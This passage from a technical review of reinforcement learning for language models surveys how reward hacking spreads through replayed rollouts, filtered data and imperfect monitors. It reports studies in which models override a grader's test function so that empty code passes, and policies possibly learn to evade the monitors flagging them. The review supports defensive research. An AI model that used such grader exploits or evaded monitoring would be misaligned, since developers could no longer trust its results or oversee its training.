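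In their theoretical account, the bias in the update grows with the distance between the current policy and the one that generated the rollouts. Each transfer of weights resets this distance. While the distance is small, the bias is at most proportional to $S\eta$. If the bias also tends to push the policy further in the direction it is already moving, drift can accumulate across cycles. They acknowledge that the bound limits only the size of the bias, and that its direction requires a separate assumption.

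Collapse here means a sudden, severe drop in the training reward, whereas during reward hacking the training reward stays high or rises. Evidence that a method prevents collapse therefore doesn't show that it prevents hacking. Such a method could even lead to more hacking, because longer training gives the policy more time to find exploits.

Song, Xu and colleagues warn that a longer period of rising reward doesn't mean the instability is gone, because a lower learning rate may only have postponed the collapse. The earlier comparison of slow and fast padding runs showed that the same caution applies to hacking.

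### Old rollouts can push the policy away

It seems natural that training on old rollouts would keep a policy close to the version that wrote them. With an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, it can do the opposite. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, show why for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the rollouts, $p$ its success rate on a prompt, and $\pi_{\text{old}}^{+}$ its distribution over successful outputs only. Without importance weights, the average update of the current policy $\pi$ on this prompt is

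$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=p\,\nabla\big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The term with the minus sign moves the policy towards the successful outputs. The other term, which comes from subtracting the average reward, moves the policy away from the old one. Its effect is zero while the two policies are identical, but once they differ, it tends to widen the difference.

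Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old policy succeeded half the time, always with output $c$, and failed half the time, always with output $w$. The update then increases $\tfrac14\log\pi(c)-\tfrac14\log\pi(w)$. Lowering the probability of $w$ from 1% to 0.01% adds 1.15 to this quantity, while letting $c$ fall from 99% to 50% subtracts only 0.17. The policy can therefore increase the quantity even while moving half its probability to outputs that appear in no rollout. DPO's loss similarly doesn't constrain where displaced probability goes.

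Sheng and colleagues saw the effect in practice. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model online on mathematics problems and saved all of its rollouts. They then restarted from the same initial model and applied the same reinforcement learning updates to the saved rollouts, in the original order. With exact arithmetic and deterministic updates, this would have reproduced the run. Instead, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose briefly, then fell almost to zero by step 100. When they truncated importance weights at 2, accuracy followed the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

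Incomplete off-policy correction lets old samples restrain an exploit, but it can also make training unstable. PPO-style clipping gives some protection because it stops lowering a failed sample's probability once that probability has fallen by a fifth. Truncating importance weights from above sets no such limit, although the weights do shrink as an output becomes rarer.

### Imitating the rollouts of an earlier run

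Sheng and colleagues propose ignoring the rewards and training the model to imitate the saved rollouts. On average, this minimises the forward KL from the old policy to the current one, so the updates now pull the policies together instead of driving them apart. Starting from the untrained model, they made one imitation update on each batch, in the original order, using both correct and incorrect answers. The model closely followed the original run's learning curve. Averaged over the whole run, its success rates on four benchmarks differed from the original's by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

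It often didn't need the whole run. The table shows the gap to the final model trained with reinforcement learning, in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of attempts per problem.

| Model and task | Before replay | Last batch only | All batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME25 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | 71.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
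| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

For the Qwen model, the trainer made repeated passes over the last batch of 4,096 rollouts, a thousandth of the total. The much smaller SmolLM2 needed the last 50 batches to come within a point.

Sheng and colleagues measured correctness and did not look for exploits, so their results can't show directly whether replay carries exploits over. It probably does, because imitation copies the distribution of the rollouts and the loss does not distinguish exploits from honest answers. If 20% of the last 4,096 rollouts contained an exploit, the model would imitate about 819 of them, and a perfect fit would reproduce the exploit 20% of the time. An exploit at 0.1% would appear in only about four rollouts, and the model might or might not learn it.

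One result supports this inference. The saved rollouts included the policy's mistakes, and the model that imitated them had nearly the same accuracy as the original, so it also failed at nearly the same rate. A behaviour that the scorer rewarded should be no harder to copy than one it penalised.

Sheng and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on rollouts from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and another on the combined rollouts of a mathematics specialist and a puzzle specialist. Both learned the relevant skills. A model trained this way on rollouts from a hacked run might learn the exploit without ever being rewarded for it, so the exploit could spread without the faulty reward model.

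It would be easy to test whether exploits carry over through older rollouts. The coding model described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* exploited its grader in 49.8% of attempts. Someone could save the last rollouts of such a run, train the original model to imitate them, and measure how often it exploits the grader. A rate near 50% would confirm that exploits carry over. Repeating the experiment without the rollouts that contain known exploits would show whether filtering is enough, or whether the model also picks up related behaviour from the rollouts that remain.

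### Early rollouts and checkpoint rollback

Imitation can also move a policy back towards its starting point. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to about 70% in the first 100 updates, while the model was learning from the latest rollouts. It then fell back to about 57% as the batches came from earlier and earlier in the run. So early rollouts can anchor a policy that imitates them, as the reference model's own pictures did in DDRL's image test, but here they also erased the accuracy gain. An anchor of this kind needs a reward alongside it, and its weight has to be low enough for the policy to improve.

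Restoring an earlier checkpoint does the same thing in one step, though none of these studies tested a rollback as a remedy for hacking. The policy may find the same exploit again, so a rollback is useful mainly when the developer also fixes the reward model, or at least removes the prompts on which the exploit earns a high reward.

Stored rollouts can undermine a rollback to an earlier checkpoint. In the reverse of the earlier 1,000-rollout example, a hacked policy that produces the exploit 20% of the time has filled the buffer, and the developer restores a checkpoint that produces it once in a thousand attempts. The buffer contains about 200 exploits, all with their old high scores. Exact importance weights of 0.005 would reduce their combined weight to 1, the same as that of the exploits in 1,000 fresh rollouts. But with a separate weight for each of 100 tokens, each weight is about 0.95,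 clipping doesn't apply, and the combined weight is about 190. The restored policy would then learn the exploit from the stored rollouts much faster than it first discovered it. A developer who rolls back the policy should also empty the buffer, or at least rescore its contents with the repaired reward model.

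## Experiments that vary the quality and coverage of the samples

Experiments on coding tasks suggest that removing the known exploits from a set of rollouts makes them only partly safe to imitate. Samples without exploits can still contain reasoning that leads to exploits. They can also be too weak to teach the policy anything, or too narrow to cover the good answers it might give.

### Samples that contain exploits

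Training a model to imitate exploits can cause misbehaviour beyond the exploits themselves. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained language models on demonstrations of reward hacking on harmless tasks, and the models became misaligned in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar spread when models learn to hack through reinforcement learning. Training on environments that are hard to hack reduced this spread.

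An experiment on Qwen3-4B tested how well filtering works on a policy's own rollouts. The prompt gave the model programming problems and mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution. If the model wrote its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one, so an empty function passed every test. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. In every GRPO run, it found the loophole within about 100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked on 79% of the test problems.

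The experimenters then added monitors that flag hacked rollouts. They either dropped the flagged rollouts from the update (screening) or kept them and subtracted 3 points from their reward, the amount a correct solution earns (penalty). They ran each setting three times.

With a monitor that was always right, both remedies worked. Hacking stayed near 0% with the penalty and reached 0.9% with screening, and both sets of models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Less accurate monitors gave erratic results:

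- A probe, which is a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations, was right about 80% of the time in the penalty runs. None of those runs hacked, but one of the three screening runs did.
- A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training. It still gave some protection as a penalty, because it caught 85–95% of the hacks and most of its errors were false alarms. With screening, two of three runs hacked.
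- When the experimenters took the perfect monitor and flipped 10% of its labels, one of the three penalty runs hacked, which brought the average to 15%.

Across all these runs, accuracy did not significantly predict hacking. Most runs either showed no hacking or rose to a hacking rate of 40–60%, and three seeds are too few to estimate how often that rise happens.

The difference between screening and penalties makes sense if we look at what happens to a missed hack. Screening roughly multiplies the push towards an exploit by the share of hacks that the monitor misses, so a 90% detection rate slows the exploit down without reversing it. A penalty can reverse it, if it is large enough. A hack that escapes earns 3.5 points (3 for apparent correctness and 0.5 for formatting). With detection rate $d$ and penalty $P$, hacks earn $3.5-dP$ on average, while an honest wrong answer earns 0.5. Hacking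 is therefore worse than failing honestly only if

$$P>\frac{3}{d}$$

The experimenters used a penalty of $P=3$, which is too small for any imperfect monitor. In the penalty run that failed, hacks earned an average reward of about 0.8, which a penalty of 4 would have lowered to −0.1. The larger penalty would also have applied to every correct solution that the monitor flagged by mistake. Even with $P=3$, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized models at equal monitor accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

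Screening can also fail. In one run, the judge became unreliable when responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and it flagged nearly everything. The few rollouts left in the batch were mostly hacks, and each had a large effect on the update. Monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy over the runs that ended in hacking, which may mean that the policies were learning to evade them. Filtering offline samples has an advantage over filtering fresh ones here, because a dataset fixed in advance can't adapt to its filter.

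Even with perfect screening, hacking rose to 0.9%, which surprised the experimenters. This probably happened because some rollouts replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These rollouts didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the batch with full reward, and replacing the function became more common.

### Clean answers with suspicious reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data with no hacks in it, and the model still hacked more. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special case, which they counted as a hack. When a system prompt (an instruction placed before the problem) told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, it hacked 28% of the time.

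The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a language-model judge and by hand, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these with the original system prompt and another copy without it, then tested both on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the prompt hacked less than before, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more.

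The answers were honest, but the reasoning before them often hinted at gaming the tests. The model mentioned the test cases in half the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct code anyway. The model had these thoughts in response to an instruction in the system prompt, so training on the traces with that prompt removed teaches it to have them without being asked.

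Training on honest examples can raise the hack rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model thinks about satisfying wrong tests on 10% of problems and hacks in half of those cases, so it hacks 5% of the time. After training, it thinks about satisfying wrong tests on 32% of problems, as in the data, but hacks in only 30% of those cases, because every example ends honestly. Its hack rate is now 9.6%. If it had started by thinking about the tests on 80% of problems, the same training would have cut its hack rate from 40% to 9.6%.

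The results on other models are consistent with this. The same 146 examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. Every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it. The transfer to other models is also evidence against a purely "subliminal" effect, in which a model passes on a trait through data with no visible connection to it. Subliminal transfer is expected to work mainly between copies of the same model.

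The evidence is still narrow, since it comes from one set of coding problems and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal agreed with readers that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable further test. If the rise in hacking then disappeared, the reasoning would be the cause. Azarbal and colleagues also say that the filtered examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. One reader objected that the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model trained that way may have learned to hack only when told to. The objection seems right, so the comparison makes the filtered data look worse than they are.

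Removing the exploits from a hacked run's stored rollouts may not make the rest safe to train on. If a policy hacks 20% of the time, many of its honest answers probably also contain reasoning about the grader.

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect in the opposite direction. The trainer adds a prompt that invites hacking during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model associates hacking with the prompt. In *Shallow Beliefs*, this reduced the broader misalignment that followed from hacking. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, it only partly prevented the hacking itself. After the prompt was removed, the model rarely hacked in some runs and nearly always hacked in others. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

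### Samples too weak to learn from

How good the samples have to be depends on what they are used for. DDRL preserved image quality using pictures generated by the model before reinforcement learning, so samples that are only meant to prevent a loss of quality don't have to be better than the starting model's output. Samples used to teach a reward model what an excellent answer looks like have to be better than what the policy usually writes.

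Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to care about excellent answers. Rank the reference model's outputs for a prompt from 0 to 1 by proxy reward, and let $g(u)$ be the true rank of an output with proxy rank $u$. If the policy reaches the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty with these ranks as rewards, its average true rank, which is also its win rate against the reference model, is

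$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the outputs that the proxy ranks highest. At $\beta=0.1$, a perfect proxy gives a win rate of 90%. If the proxy ranks the worst half of outputs in reverse order, the win rate is still 89.8%. If it ranks the best half in reverse, the win rate drops to 60%. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so the amount of drift is the same.

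The theorem describes mistakes about fairly common outputs. Because the rewards are ranks, no output can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as before, or ten times in this example, so a one-in-a-million exploit would stay rare. Ordinary rewards can score an exploit far above everything else, which can let it dominate the outputs, as the repeated sentence did earlier.

Strong answers are easy to get from a better model, but they also differ from the policy's answers in ways unrelated to quality. If the better model often uses headings, a reward model trained on its answers may learn to reward headings. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from other models to 5,000 of the policy's own did not make an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model better at guiding the policy. They note that others have succeeded with far larger datasets, of up to 20 million samples.

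Their alternative is a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 writes a first version from the prompt alone. It then compares two strong answers and adds or sharpens criteria to capture what distinguishes them. The next round rescores all the candidates and compares the new top two. For one medical question, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed. During training, a smaller model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

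The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong or weak answers, with ties counted as errors. All figures are percentages.

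| Training | General wins | Health wins | Finance wins | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 | – | – |
| Imitating great answers | 35.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 | – | – |
| Rubric from the prompt only | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
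| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Better samples gave better policies in all three domains. Rubrics built from great answers also beat direct imitation of great answers, although outside finance, rubrics built from a single pair did so only narrowly. Going from one pair to four changes both the number of revisions and the material, and no run used four good pairs, so the two effects cannot be separated.

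In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained on the first rubric, or on a rubric revised with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. With four diverse pairs, the decline came much later, so the better rubrics delayed reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates can't reveal its blind spots, but scores on professional benchmarks in the two fields showed the same pattern.

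### Samples too narrow to cover good answers

The last two rows of the table compare great answers from one model with great answers from several. Using several models raised the win rate by 3 points in health and by about 1 point in the other domains. Agreement on strong pairs fell from 49.2% to 47.9%, which is within the noise for 1,000 prompts, so better ranking of strong answers doesn't obviously explain the gain. Diverse answers may instead have added criteria that blocked more exploits.

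A narrow dataset can cause problems even when every sample is good, as in the sparse-data failures that motivated POWER, and filtering out hacks can make a dataset narrower. If a policy hacks on 28% of its attempts at a problem, ten attempts will almost certainly include an honest one. If it hacks on 90%, the chance of an honest one is 65%, and at 99% it is just under 10%. The filter therefore removes the problems the policy hacks most often, where honest samples would be most useful as an anchor. One reader of Azarbal and colleagues' post proposed that such selection could also explain part of their result. If the remaining problems are hard to hack, the data would contain plenty of thinking about hacks but few chances to act on it. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

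### Updating the reward model to match the policy

Developers can update the reward model to be accurate on the policy's current outputs, instead of restricting the policy to outputs where the reward model is already accurate. The obvious way is to collect new human comparisons of the current outputs, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to update the reward model using only the old comparisons.

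A small reward model can't be right everywhere, so even unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's outputs may not make it accurate on what the policy writes later. Their method, OCRM, gives each comparison an importance weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to write both responses:

$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}$$

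Here $\pi_1$ is the initial policy, which generated the responses. If the preferred summary has become ten times as likely and the rejected one a fifth as likely, the pair gets twice the weight. After every 100,000 training samples, the trainer refits the reward model with new weights, resets PPO's critic, and makes the current policy the reference for the KL penalty.

A gold model labelled the comparisons and evaluated the final policies. The table shows the percentage of the policies' outputs that the gold model preferred to the reference responses in the datasets.

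| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

OCRM did better in every comparison, though only the first column averages several seeds. It also had a higher gold score at a given KL divergence than PPO did at any of five penalty weights. Moving the reference model weakens the penalty, as the earlier formula for repeated rounds showed, but a weaker penalty alone evidently doesn't produce the same gain.

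It is less clear how much the importance weights contribute. Exact weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a thousand times as likely then gets a weight of 1.007, and a weight doubles only if the pair's probability grows by a factor of about $e^{693}$. The refitted reward model must therefore be close to one retrained without weights. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so most of the gain came from moving the reference. The comparison didn't include a reward model refitted with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much the weighting adds.

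Reweighting also can't train the reward model to penalize an exploit that appears in none of the comparisons. Computing the weights requires the initial policy's probability for every response, so the method doesn't work when people or unknown models wrote the responses.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new comparisons in each of four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They ran most settings with eight seeds. They compared three ways of using the accumulated comparisons: keeping all of them, keeping only the latest 1,000, and drawing 1,000 from all rounds.

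All three sets of comparisons prevented the collapse seen in the first round, where the gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats of KL. Keeping all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Since those two sets are the same size, the advantage of keeping everything probably comes mostly from having 4,000 comparisons by the last round instead of 1,000, and only a little from the older data covering outputs that are absent from the newer data.

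Policies that restarted from the initial model each round were the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimised early and didn't recover, even with a better reward model. Starting partway between the old and new weights helped on average but couldn't fix the worst runs. This is direct evidence for combining a rollback with a repaired reward model, which worked better than repairing the reward model alone or averaging the weights.

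Wolf and colleagues found that the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four under every design they tried. Their policy had only 410 million parameters and their reward models at most 160 million. The larger reward models did better, so the remaining overoptimisation might shrink with scale.

### What to check before using a dataset as an anchor

The first step is to read samples for exploits rather than rely on a filter. If 300 randomly chosen samples contain none, the true rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number read). Extra samples are worth reading where the filter is weakest, which in the Qwen3-4B experiment was on the longest responses.

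Experimenters should record which model wrote each sample and under what prompt. If the prompt encouraged hacking, they should either remove the samples or keep the prompt in during training. For old rollouts, they should also record the original probabilities, which are needed to compute the importance weights, and set an age limit.

A trial run can catch problems that reading the samples misses. The developer trains a copy of the starting model on the dataset alone, with no reward, and measures how often it uses known exploits and how a held-out judge rates its answers. A second copy, trained on the same number of the starting model's own ordinary outputs, serves as a control. If the first copy hacks more than the control, the dataset teaches the exploit or the reasoning behind it, even if every answer looks clean. If the first copy's answers are worse, the samples are too weak, and the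 loss on the dataset will work against the reward.

The developer should sort the training prompts by type and count the samples for each type before and after filtering. Prompts that lost most of their samples to the filter need new ones, written by people or by a model that doesn't hack. If none are available, it is safer to leave those prompts out of reinforcement learning until someone fixes the scorer.
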